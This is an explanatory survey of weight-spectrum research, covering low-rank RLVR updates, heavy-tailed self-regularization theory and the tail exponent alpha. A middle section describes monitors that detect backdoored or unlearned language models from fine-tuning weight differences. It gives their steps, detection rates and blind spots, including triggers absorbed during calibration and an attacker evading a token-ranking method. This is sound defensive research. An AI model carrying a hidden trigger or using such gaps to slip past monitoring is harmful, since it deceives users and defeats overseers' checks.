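Learning in the principal subspace isn't always harmful. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) started LoRA from the top singular vectors, gave them equal length, and gradually lowered the learning rate. Its method was stable and performed best of those compared. Zhu and colleagues (2025) had found that PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the same vectors without giving them equal length, had no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods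 for RLVR* (2025) also found that PiSSA failed, as did a version that starts from the smallest singular vectors. These earlier failures may have had more to do with the scale of the starting values and the learning rate than with the choice of directions.

### The spectrum of the update

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps only the largest singular term of each RLVR weight difference and rescales it to the norm of the full difference. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) notes that such rank-one updates largely recover the trained model's performance. However, *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) finds that the top term doesn't account for most of the difference's squared norm, and that the other singular values decline slowly.

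These findings are compatible because of the rescaling. If the top term holds 4% of the squared norm, rescaling makes it five times as strong. The test shows that this direction can improve reasoning, but not that it produces most of the gain at its strength in the trained model.

*Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the effective rank of LoRA updates in eight models at four learning rates. The effective rank fell at every learning rate under reinforcement learning. Under supervised fine-tuning, it fell at the lowest and highest learning rates, but at the intermediate ones it began to rise after about 25 steps.

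To find the cause, the experiments changed SFT into reinforcement learning one step at a time. Training on the model's own correct answers instead of provided answers made little difference. The pattern switched when the average reward for each prompt was subtracted, so that below-average answers counted against the model. Generating new answers during training added little more. In this setting, the switch came from subtracting the average reward rather than from reinforcement learning as a whole.

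At low learning rates, the singular subspaces of ΔW also rotated faster under reinforcement learning than under SFT. This is consistent with the small rotations that Zhu and colleagues found in W, because an update can keep changing direction while staying too small to rotate the singular vectors of the full matrix much.

### Monitoring a model through its weight difference

Because ΔW isolates what fine-tuning added, it can help find behavior that someone has hidden in a model. A backdoored model, for instance, behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in the prompt. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, built a monitor that needs no examples of the trigger:

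1. Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, and take the SVD of the difference for each layer's attention-output and MLP output matrices.
2. Keep the top 20 output directions of each matrix, which gives 40 per layer.
3. Run the model on ordinary conversations and record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between any token's activations and each direction.
4. Flag a new input if any token falls outside a recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

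With t directions, the false-positive rate on the nth ordinary input is at most about 2t/n, because each direction has one maximum and one minimum, and each of the n inputs is equally likely to set either one. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% only after about 256,000 inputs.

The table shows how often the monitor flagged inputs containing a trigger, or questions about topics a model had been trained to forget. False positives are ordinary conversations that the monitor flagged.

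| Fine-tuned model | Flagged before answering | Flagged by end of answer | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA backdoors, four of five types | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA backdoor, multiple triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning backdoors | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoors from poisoned human feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 86% | 91% | 1.8% |
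| Unlearned hazardous knowledge | 34% | 36% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned harmful content | 89% | 95% | 0.9% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the weak result in the second row to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" being common in the ordinary conversations. Detection was much better with other words. This suggests that any trigger that appears while the monitor is learning the normal range becomes part of that range. For the same reason, the monitor may flag a trigger once and fail to flag it the next time.

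The monitor also depends on the original weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights directly, detection was perfect for some models and near chance for others.

### Reading the difference as words

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated the top directions of ΔW into tokens. Their best method multiplies each direction by a matrix that estimates how later layers transform it, then applies the unembedding. In 11 of 12 tests on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a word naming the hidden behavior was among the first ten tokens. Scoring requires knowing that word in advance, so the result measures how informative the token lists are, not how often an auditor would recognize a backdoor.

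Methods that compare activations or outputs on ordinary text did much worse when the backdoored model had been trained to match the original on that text. The weight-based method was mostly unaffected, but other changes to training kept it from detecting the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as highly in the controls, so a high rank shows that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a phrase, but not that the phrase activates a backdoor.

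*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows that comparing a fine-tuned model only with its original can mislead. Khilar ranked every token by how strongly ΔW acts on it, without using the SVD. The rankings from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so they mostly reflected the shared original model. After Khilar standardized each token's score against several harmless fine-tunes, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. An attacker who knew the method could evade it without weakening the backdoor. Restoring all the weights the method uses to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so the method finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind it.

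## What is the heavy-tailed theory of weight spectra?

A weight difference is useful only to someone who has the original model, but Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed that the final weights are enough to judge how well a layer was trained. Their theory, heavy-tailed self-regularization (HTSR), is about the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N, where N is the number of rows in W, and does not use the singular vectors. Each λ is a squared singular value of W divided by N.

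### From random to heavy-tailed

The theory grew out of the observation that in large, well-performing networks, the eigenvalue densities of trained layers often decline slowly, without the sharp edge of the Marchenko–Pastur bulk. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its density falls more slowly than an exponential, so very large values are rare but not negligible.

*SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs's restatement and extension of the theory, notes that the individual weights in these layers usually follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails are exponential rather than heavy. Shuffling the weights of a well-trained layer typically gives a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum, so the original spectrum's heavy tail must come from how the weights are arranged. Martin and Mahoney argue that training builds up correlations among the weights, and that these correlations regularize the network without an added penalty.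 They call this effect "self-regularization."

The heavy-tailed theory describes "5+1" phases, with rank collapse as the extra one. The table follows the version in *SETOL*, where α measures how fast the tail of the spectrum falls.

| Phase | Spectrum | α |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | Marchenko–Pastur bulk | Not applicable |
| Bulk with spikes | Bulk plus a few outliers | Not applicable |
| Weakly heavy-tailed | Tail that falls quickly | Above 6 |
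| Heavy-tailed | Tail that falls slowly | 2 to 6 |
| Very heavy-tailed | A few eigenvalues dominate | 1 to 2 |
| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues at zero | Not applicable |

*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) divides the same progression differently. In its version, eigenvalues first "bleed out" of the bulk's edge and then separate into spikes. Next the bulk loses its edge, and finally the whole spectrum becomes heavy-tailed. The paper illustrates the phases with one layer of a small image classifier, trained with different batch sizes. The training loss was below 0.01 in every case, so networks that fit their training data about equally well can be in different phases.

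### Estimating alpha

HTSR models the tail as a power law, with a density proportional to λ^(−α) above some cutoff λ₀. Doubling λ divides this density by 4 if α is 2 and by 64 if α is 6, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. Given a cutoff and the n eigenvalues above it, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

α = 1 + n / [ln(λ₁/λ₀) + ln(λ₂/λ₀) + … + ln(λₙ/λ₀)]

The Hill estimator uses the same formula, and the two methods differ only in how they choose the cutoff. With the Hill estimator, an analyst decides in advance how many eigenvalues belong to the tail and uses the next largest eigenvalue as the cutoff λ₀. The other method, which the open-source tool WeightWatcher uses, computes α for many cutoffs and keeps the cutoff that minimizes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions.

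For example, suppose the eigenvalues above a cutoff of 2 are 16, 8 and 4. Their ratios to the cutoff are 8, 4 and 2, whose natural logarithms add up to 4.16, so α is 1 + 3/4.16, or about 1.72. The table shows how α changes with the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Eigenvalues above it | α |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16, 8, 4 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 16, 8, 4 | 2.02 |
| 4 | 16, 8 | 1.96 |
| 8 | 16 | 2.44 |

Under the theory, an α of 1.72 indicates overfitting and 2.02 is nearly ideal, yet both values come from the same eigenvalues. Three eigenvalues are too few for a reliable estimate. The standard error is roughly (α − 1)/√n, which is 0.42 for the first row but only 0.2 for an α of 3 estimated from 100 eigenvalues. Even with a larger sample, though, the estimate still depends on the cutoff if the spectrum isn't a power law. If these eigenvalues kept halving, to 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, lowering the cutoff would push α steadily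 toward 1.

Real layers have this problem too. Martin and Hinrichs show that two different cutoffs fit a layer of the image classifier VGG19 almost equally well by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. They suspect that one group failed to find power laws because it didn't estimate α and the cutoff jointly. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, warn that setting the cutoff too high leaves too small a tail and makes α too large.

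They also report an average α of 0.9 for one layer of a network whose test accuracy had collapsed. The formula above can't produce a value below 1, so their fit presumably also included an upper limit on λ, which WeightWatcher can select. Values of α from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same fitting rules.

### How researchers read alpha

In HTSR, a lower α means that a layer has learned stronger correlations. The ideal value is 2, and a value below that suggests overfitting. Martin and Hinrichs report that α lies between 2 and 6 in 80% to 90% of the layers of large, well-trained networks and is rarely below 2 in the best ones.

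Other papers differ on where these boundaries lie. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) also uses 2 and 6, but *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) counts only layers with an α between 2 and 4 as well regularized and calls those above 4 under-trained. Prakash and Martin put the upper limit at about 5 to 6 and say that it can depend on the matrix's shape. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) interprets values below 2 favorably, as a sign that parts of a network have specialized. Depending on the paper, a layer with an α of 5 could therefore be considered healthy or under-trained, and one with an α of 1.8 could be considered specialized or overfitted.

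The lower boundary, α = 2, also has more theoretical support than the upper boundary, α = 6. HTSR bases both on random matrices with independent, heavy-tailed entries, whose density falls as |w|^(−(μ+1)) for large weights w. For very large matrices, the theory uses α = 1 + μ/2, so the lower boundary corresponds to μ = 2. The upper boundary corresponds to μ = 4, for which the formula gives α = 3. The value of 6 comes from fitting power laws to matrices of ordinary size, where the estimates of α are larger and vary with the matrix's shape. Martin and Hinrichs add that an α above 6 is uninformative because so little of the tail is left to measure.

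Whether α tracks a model's quality is a separate, empirical question, and in some cases it doesn't. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) describes a model that has far more layers with α below 6 than its ordinary counterpart but a 27.9% higher validation loss.

### What changes at 2 and at 3

The mean of a power-law density is proportional to the integral of λ · λ^(−α), which diverges when α is 2 or less. The variance depends on the integral of λ² · λ^(−α), which diverges when α is 3 or less. At α = 2.5, well inside the range that the theory considers healthy, the variance of the eigenvalues is therefore already infinite, while the mean is still finite. Some papers disagree about the variance. *SETOL* says that it becomes infinite below 2 and argues that this makes 2 a critical value, because a layer with infinite variance would have difficulty learning more.

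The argument works better if it refers to the variance of the weights. The mean eigenvalue of WᵀW/N equals the mean squared weight, which is the variance of the weights if they average zero. An α of 2 or less makes the mean eigenvalue infinite, so the variance of the weights is infinite too. This agrees with the random matrices above, whose entries have infinite variance when μ is 2 or less. *SETOL* also later describes layers with an α below 2 as having anomalously large variance.

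A real matrix has finitely many entries, so its mean and variance are always finite. In practice, an α below 2 means that a few eigenvalues make up much of the total. If the eigenvalues were independent draws from a power law with an α of 1.5, the stable rank of a large matrix would average about 2, whatever its size. With an α of 3, it would grow roughly as the square root of the number of eigenvalues.

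### SETOL's explanation

SETOL stands for "semi-empirical theory of learning." It tries to derive HTSR's rules from statistical mechanics, using a trained layer as a "teacher" and imagining many random "student" matrices with the same type of spectrum. The layer's quality is the average overlap between students and teacher. If S is a student and T the teacher, the overlap is the matrix SᵀT/N, and the theory averages its squared Frobenius norm. Turning this average into a formula for α requires several assumptions:

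- Each layer contributes independently, so the quality of a model is the product of the qualities of its layers.
- The inputs are uncorrelated Gaussian noise, and the structure of real data enters only through the measured spectrum.
- Everything that helps the layer on new data lies in the singular directions of the tail.
- The eigenvalues in the tail multiply to 1, or equivalently, their logarithms add up to 0.

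Under these assumptions, quality becomes a sum over the tail's eigenvalues. With further approximations, Martin and Hinrichs derive α and a related measure, α·log₁₀(λ_max), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue.

The third assumption can be tested, because it implies that a network would have the same test error if it kept only the tails. Staats and colleagues found that deleting small singular values from Pythia's MLP matrices damaged the model, which is evidence against the assumption, at least for matrices of that type.

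The fourth gives a second way to choose a cutoff, which is to multiply the eigenvalues together from the largest downward until the product reaches 1. This cutoff need not match the one from the power-law fit, but Martin and Hinrichs predict that the two coincide when a layer is ideally trained. They report good agreement near an α of 2 in a three-layer network and in many pretrained models. This is the strongest part of the theory because the prediction could have failed.

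But it doesn't explain why the ideal α should be 2. In an exact power law, the average of ln(λ/λ₀) is 1/(α − 1), so the eigenvalues multiply to 1 when λ₀ = e^(−1/(α−1)). That is 0.37 for an α of 2 and 0.61 for an α of 3, so any exponent can satisfy the condition at the right scale. The scale depends on how the weights are normalized, since doubling every weight changes the product but not α. Martin and Hinrichs acknowledge that the analysis must choose a normalization and that SETOL doesn't require the best α to be 2. They argue for 2 from the observed agreement and from an analogy with physics, in which 2 marks a boundary between a phase that generalizes and one that overfits.

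### Heavy tails with and without gradient noise

One possible cause of heavy tails is the noise from training on small random batches. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, and then adds a small constant. The weight usually shrinks, because 0.5 × 1.5 is 0.75, but an occasional run of 1.5s makes it very large. After many steps, the probability density of the weight's size has a power-law tail with exponent 2. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (Hodgkinson and Mahoney, 2020) studies this mechanism but leaves open whether it also produces heavy-tailed spectra. In its present form, the mechanism doesn't fit the main observation, because it predicts heavy-tailed weights, and trained networks have heavy-tailed spectra without heavy-tailed weights.

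Heavy tails can also form without gradient noise. Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, trained small two-layer networks on synthetic data, using the whole dataset at every step. With Adam, a large first step pushed one eigenvalue out of the bulk, and in many runs a heavy tail followed. By Liu's fitted formula, doubling the first outlier's distance from the bulk shortens the time until the tail appears by about 35%, while doubling the number of input dimensions lengthens it by about 71%. The formula accounts for 68% of the variation in this time among runs that developed a tail.

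Plain gradient descent didn't produce a heavy tail at any tested setting. According to Liu, earlier work by Kothapalli and colleagues had found that large full-batch steps could produce one with either gradient descent or Adam. Liu also proves that Adam doesn't guarantee a heavy tail, because its updates can stay at rank one if every gradient lies along the same pair of singular vectors. Liu's definition of a heavy tail is fairly loose, since it allows the observed and fitted cumulative distributions to differ by up to 35 percentage points.

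### Heavy tails from the task

The tail could instead come from what the network has to learn. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two-layer networks with quadratic activations, trained to imitate a target of the same kind. It studies the weights that minimize the loss with weight decay, so the results don't depend on the path of training. The learned spectrum is the target's spectrum plus noise, with a constant subtracted from every eigenvalue and negative results set to zero. Weight decay causes the subtraction, as it does for the singular values of matrix products in Kobayashi and colleagues' linear network.

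If the target's ith largest eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−g), the number of eigenvalues above x is proportional to x^(−1/g), which corresponds to a density with

α = 1 + 1/g

With enough data, the learned weights have the same exponent. With less data, the theory gives rank collapse, isolated outliers, or a bulk with outliers, so it reproduces several of HTSR's phases. The bulk is learned noise, and the outliers are learned features. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) similarly found that the heavy-tailed part of the spectrum in trained networks lined up with the directions the target function depended on.

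This account makes a precise prediction that can be tested by choosing g before training and then measuring α. It also conflicts with the claim that 2 is always the ideal α, because 2 would be ideal only for targets with g = 1. The analysis requires g to be above 1/2, which keeps α below 3, so it can't explain the values from 3 to 6 that also count as healthy under HTSR. The derivation relies on an unproved conjecture, but simulations with up to 800 input dimensions agree closely with it.

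The task can't be the only cause of heavy tails in real networks. Hodgkinson and colleagues point out that if heavy tails simply passed from the data to the weights, different architectures trained on the same data would have similar exponents. Earlier measurements show that the exponents differ between architectures.

### Heavy tails from weaker repulsion

Hodgkinson and colleagues propose that a network's structure also affects the spectrum by weakening the repulsion between eigenvalues. This repulsion keeps the spectrum of an ordinary random matrix compact. The eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix with independent entries are the entries themselves, so they don't repel each other. The model covers the range between these two cases with a parameter κ, which is larger when repulsion is stronger. As κ goes to infinity, the spectrum approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law.

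The estimate of κ depends on the structure of a matrix that compares a network's behavior across its training examples. With 1,000 examples and 10 outputs, κ is 10,000 if the matrix has no special structure and about 100 if its eigenvectors are products of one pattern over examples and one over outputs. It is about 9 if only the outputs of the same example interact, and 0 if the matrix is diagonal. In the model, correlations in the data and a lower training "temperature", meaning less randomness in where training ends up, also influence the tail.

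For such comparison matrices, the model gives a true power law with α = 1 + (κ/2)(1/q − 1), where q is a shape parameter below 1. For weight matrices it gives something else. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, write the density for large λ as proportional to

λ^(κ/2q + κ/2 − 1) · e^(−βλ)

where β sets the scale. The exponential eventually makes this tail thin, as in the formula of Olsen and colleagues. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the curve keeps getting steeper. When κ is close to zero, its local exponent is 1 + βλ, which is 2 at λ = 1/β and 6 at λ = 5/β. A power law fitted to this density could therefore give any α in HTSR's healthy range, depending on the cutoff.

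The model predicts that networks with more rigid structure have heavier-tailed spectra, even when trained on the same data. An experiment could refute this by imposing different structures on networks and measuring their spectra. Fitting κ to a trained network is a weaker test, because κ can be adjusted to fit spectra of many shapes. In 2025, Hodgkinson and colleagues considered it too early to link κ to how well a network generalizes.

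Wilson and colleagues try to make that link. They derive a score for the final layer, called the free energy, for which lower is better. When its regularization parameter is set to the best value, the score is, up to a constant, half the logarithm of the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. For eigenvalues of 16, 8 and 4, these means are 9.33 and 8, and half the logarithm of their ratio is 0.077. Three equal eigenvalues give 0, the lowest possible value, so an even spectrum scores better than a heavy-tailed one by this measure alone.

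Under their theorem, there is an optimal ratio κ/β, and once a layer reaches it, a larger κ lowers the score further. They describe a larger κ as heavier, the reverse of the 2025 paper, because they hold β fixed. With β fixed, raising κ increases the mean and all the large eigenvalues. But at the optimal ratio the mean is fixed, so a larger κ makes the tail lighter. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why heavier tails would be better.

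It also hasn't been properly tested on image classifiers. Wilson and colleagues report that test error was lowest when κ/β reached its predicted optimum. But that optimum is the ratio at which the mean eigenvalue equals a preset value, which they took from the weights at the epoch with the lowest test error. If the model fits the spectrum well, κ/β must therefore reach its optimum at that epoch. They list the need to tune the preset value afterward as a limitation. A rule for setting it before training would make the result a testable prediction.

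## Does the tail exponent measure how well a model was trained?

The tail exponent α gives some information about how well a model was trained, but how much depends on the comparison. Among networks with the same architecture, a lower α has often gone with better results, but this relationship can disappear or reverse when the networks differ in depth or design.

### The survey of public models

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, analyzed hundreds of public image and language models. They computed several measures from the weights alone and compared them with published test accuracies.

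Some of these measures describe the scale of the weights. The spectral norm, for example, doubles when every weight is doubled. Others, such as α, describe only the shape of the spectrum and don't change when the weights are doubled. A third kind combines scale and shape, such as "weighted alpha", which multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of that layer's largest eigenvalue, then averages over layers.

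The table shows R², the share of the variation in test error that a straight-line fit accounts for, in four series of image classifiers.

| Series | Models | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Weighted alpha does best in the two ResNet series, and the spectral norm in the other two. Three of the series have only four to six models, which differ mainly in depth, so almost any quantity that changes steadily with depth would fit well. The table omits the average α, which Martin and colleagues say does less well at this task, so these correlations are not evidence for α on its own.

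Their summary of the wider collection covers 108 of more than 400 image models. It leaves out series with fewer than five models. It also leaves out series in which, contrary to the theory, the measures didn't rise with test error, so it can't show how often the measures work.

High correlations with accuracy are also possible without any theory of heavy tails. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) used simple statistics of the weights to rank convolutional networks by accuracy, with an R² above 0.98. Unlike α, those predictors had to be trained on networks with known accuracies.

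The best evidence for α itself in the survey is a comparison of two language models with the same number of layers. Martin and colleagues describe OpenAI's original GPT as poorly trained because its dataset was deficient, while GPT-2 small had more and better data. The norms and weighted alpha all wrongly ranked GPT as the better model. Weighted alpha, which should be lower for a better model, was 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT-2 small. The average α ranked them correctly. Some layers of GPT had an α as high as 12, while no layer of GPT-2 small was above 6.

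The average α was 3.82 for GPT-2 medium, 3.97 for large and 3.81 for XL, so it barely distinguished these larger models. This suggests that α is more useful for detecting a badly trained model than for ranking good ones, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

### Tests on language models

Yang, Theisen and colleagues, including Martin and Mahoney, ran a more systematic test in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022). They trained 360 transformers on translation data, varying the amount of data, the model size and the training settings. They also analyzed 51 public models from eight families, and compared 28 measures in all.

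The goal was to predict test error, while most earlier work tried to predict the generalization gap, the difference between test error and training error. The two can rank models differently. For example, a model with 20% training error and 22% test error has a smaller gap than one with 10% and 15% (2 points versus 5), but it does worse on new data. Measures that use the training data predicted the gap well, but none predicted test error satisfactorily. Measures of the spectrum's shape consistently predicted model quality better than measures of its scale did.

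This supports the shape of the spectrum as a measure of training quality more than it supports α, because the shape measures also included the parameters of other curves and the quality of the fit. For poorly trained models, a power law with an exponential cutoff was more reliable than a pure power law. Yang and colleagues warn that estimates of α can be unstable and that analysts shouldn't rely on them alone. They also don't expect any measure that ignores the data to track test error across all models.

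### Many of the tails are not power laws

If a spectrum has a power-law tail with exponent α, the share of eigenvalues above x is proportional to x^(−(α−1)). On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with a slope of −(α−1). A Hill plot shows the slope near each eigenvalue, so it has a plateau if the tail follows a power law and keeps changing if it doesn't.

Thamm and colleagues made Hill plots for four layers of image classifiers, averaging the slope over 20 neighboring eigenvalues. They found no convincing plateau in three of the layers. In the fourth, from VGG19, the slope corresponded to an α of about 2 for intermediate eigenvalues and about 3 for the largest. The standard fit gives this layer an α of 2.07, which is nearly ideal according to the heavy-tailed theory.

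They also ran a formal test on eight layers. It fits a power law, generates 2,500 artificial samples from the fitted curve, and checks how often those samples match the curve as badly as the real eigenvalues do. They rejected the power law if this happened less than 5% of the time, or if a power law with an exponential cutoff fit significantly better.

| Network | Layer | Fitted α | Power law rejected? |
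|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 2 | 2.51 | Yes |
| Small convolutional network | 2 | 2.14 | No |
| AlexNet | Dense 1 | 2.29 | Yes |
| AlexNet | Dense 2 | 2.25 | Yes |
| AlexNet | Dense 3 | 3.02 | No |
| VGG19 | Dense 1 | 2.27 | Yes |
| VGG19 | Dense 2 | 2.19 | Yes |
| VGG19 | Dense 3 | 2.07 | Yes |

All eight exponents are in the theory's healthy range, but six of the eight tails aren't power laws. One layer of the fully connected network had an α of 2.51, yet the network didn't generalize well. It classified every training image correctly but only 55.4% of new ones.

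Martin and Hinrichs blamed one group's failure to find power laws on estimating α and the cutoff separately. That can't explain these rejections, because the formal test estimates the two together. Martin and Mahoney (2021) give a better reply in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, where they care less about the exact form of the tail than about how heavy it is. A fitted exponent can indeed rank spectra even if the curve is wrong. But the boundaries at 2 and 6 come from matrices with power-law tails, so they are harder to justify for layers without such tails. Thamm and colleagues accept α as a heuristic for describing spectra, but not as a real property of the tail.

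### A trend that reverses between groups

Martin and Mahoney tested α on about 150 image classifiers from a public contest on predicting how well networks generalize. The models came in groups, and those in the same group had the same depth but different training settings, such as batch size, dropout and weight decay.

They measured the relationship between α and test accuracy with Kendall's τ, which is −1 if the more accurate model always has the lower α and 0 if there is no relationship. In the four groups trained to recognize house numbers, τ was −0.25, −0.67, −0.74 and −0.87. At −0.74, the more accurate model has the lower α in about 87% of pairs. Within every group, more accurate models tended to have lower α, as the theory predicts. But when they pooled the groups, accuracy rose with α.

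Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. These invented numbers show how it can happen:

| Depth | α | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 3.0 | 90% |
| Shallow | 3.2 | 89% |
| Shallow | 3.4 | 88% |
| Deep | 4.0 | 95% |
| Deep | 4.2 | 94% |
| Deep | 4.4 | 93% |

At each depth, accuracy falls by one point whenever α rises by 0.2. But across all six models, the correlation between α and accuracy is +0.81, because the deep models have both higher α and higher accuracy. Choosing between a shallow and a deep model by taking the one with lower α would therefore always select the less accurate model.

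The contest's other set, VGG-like networks trained on CIFAR-10, showed no reversal. Its six groups had τ between −0.10 and −0.55.

Martin and Mahoney argue that weighted alpha corrects the problem because the spectral norm captures differences in depth that α misses. Weighted alpha removed the reversal among the house-number models. But in five of the six VGG-like groups it was almost unrelated to accuracy, and in the sixth the correlation had the wrong sign (τ = +0.70). Martin and Mahoney consider most of the VGG-like models overtrained, since test accuracy tended to fall as training accuracy rose. That may explain the failure, but someone without test data wouldn't know that a model was overtrained.

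The quality of the power-law fit to the spectrum also correlated with test accuracy. Among the house-number models, the average R² was 0.71 for fit quality and 0.58 for α.

### Lower alpha and higher loss

A small change in architecture can also make α misleading. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* trained GPT-2-style models, some with layer normalization and others with Dynamic Tanh, a replacement that squeezes each activation into a fixed range. The table shows the average α and the change in validation loss after training on 118 million tokens.

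| Parameters | α, ordinary | α, replacement | Loss with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 4.18 | 2.76 | 18.8% higher |
| 124 million | 4.27 | 3.25 | 12.8% higher |
| 354 million | 4.14 | 3.71 | 13.4% higher |
| 1.3 billion | 5.24 | 4.59 | 10.4% higher |
| 3.78 billion | 5.44 | 4.04 | 27.9% higher |

At every size, the model with the lower α performs worse. In the largest pair, 92.2% of the layers in the model with Dynamic Tanh had an α below 6, compared with 63.6% in the ordinary model. According to the paper, limiting the activations forces structure onto the weights, whether or not the model has learned more from its data.

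The losses are averages over three training runs, but the exponents come from one run each. The 27.9% difference is just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.078). All the models were trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, so the result may not hold for fully trained ones. Still, the difference was in the same direction in all five pairs.

Martin and colleagues advised caution when using their measures to compare very different architectures. The same caution is needed when models differ in only one component, as these pairs do, or in size. Among the ordinary models, the one with 1.3 billion parameters had a lower loss than the one with 64 million (3.35 compared with 3.63), but a higher α.

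The same experiments support α as a measure of how well a model was trained when architecture and size are both fixed. Increasing the training data from 1 million to 118 million tokens lowered the average α in all ten combinations of size and normalization. In the smallest ordinary model, for example, α fell from 5.37 to 4.18 while the loss fell from 9.38 to 3.63.

### Comparing the layers of one model

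Researchers also use α to find undertrained layers within a model, but layers often have different shapes, and shape alone changes α. If the Hill estimator treats the upper half of the eigenvalues as the tail, the Marchenko–Pastur law implies an α of about 2.1 for a large random square matrix and about 3.5 for one with four times as many rows as columns. The square matrix has a lower α because its eigenvalues are more spread out, ranging from 0 to 4 (with a noise scale of 1) rather than from 0.25 to 2.25. Under this fitting rule, an α near 2 is therefore not evidence that a layer has been trained.

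Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, propose a correction called FARMS. For an ordinary weight matrix, it works as follows:

1. Cut overlapping blocks from the matrix, using the same ratio of rows to columns for every layer in the model.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of each block.
3. Merge the eigenvalues from all the blocks into one spectrum.
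4. Estimate α from the merged spectrum.

Square blocks worked best in their tests on image classifiers. They evaluated FARMS by adding it to methods that already use α to treat layers differently. One of these, AlphaPruning, removes more weights from layers with a higher α. When AlphaPruning and another pruning method, SparseGPT, together removed 80% of LLaMA-7B's weights, adding FARMS lowered perplexity from 96.0 to 79.4. At 70%, perplexity changed only from 18.66 to 18.53, within the variation between runs. The 79.4 was also the best result from 16 combinations of block size and number of blocks, though 14 of the 16 were better than AlphaPruning alone.

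Another method, TempBalance, gives layers with a higher α a larger learning rate. FARMS raised TempBalance's average accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, depending on the network. The effect of shape is clearer when TempBalance includes very elongated layers, such as a final layer of 512 × 100, which it normally leaves out. Including them lowered the accuracy of VGG19 from 74.19% to 73.22% without FARMS, but did not lower it with FARMS.

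These results show that shape distorts comparisons between layers and that correcting for it is useful, but they don't directly show that the corrected α measures how well a layer was trained. Hu and colleagues report that α is more similar across layers, and usually lower, in networks trained with FARMS, and they take this as a sign of better training. But the method adjusts learning rates to even out α, so we would expect the values to be more similar.

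Cutting a matrix into blocks can also hide weak signals. If a learned direction is spread evenly over a square matrix, its strength halves in a block with half the rows and half the columns, while the noise scale falls only to 71% of its original value. A signal 1.2 times as strong as the full matrix's noise scale would therefore produce an outlier in the full matrix but not in the block.

### Following one training run

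Comparing checkpoints of one run avoids these problems, because the architecture and matrix shapes stay the same. Prakash and Martin tracked α in a small fully connected network trained on only 1,000 MNIST digit images, without weight decay. They trained it for 10 million steps, far past grokking.

| Stage | Steps | α, first layer | α, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits only the training images | 100,000 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
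| Highest test accuracy | 1 million | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| After the collapse | 10 million | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Test accuracy eventually collapsed to about 50%, although the network still classified all its training images correctly. The second layer's α fell below 2 before and during the collapse. Weight size, activation sparsity and two other measures tracked the earlier stages but didn't distinguish the collapse from them.

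This is good evidence that α can reveal a change that training accuracy doesn't show. But α fell both while the network improved and while it got worse, so an analyst who sees α falling also needs to know the value below which a further fall is a bad sign. A boundary of 2 worked here, but the experiment covers only one small network and one dataset. The healthy range of 2 to 6 wouldn't have identified the first stage as a problem, because both layers were already inside it.

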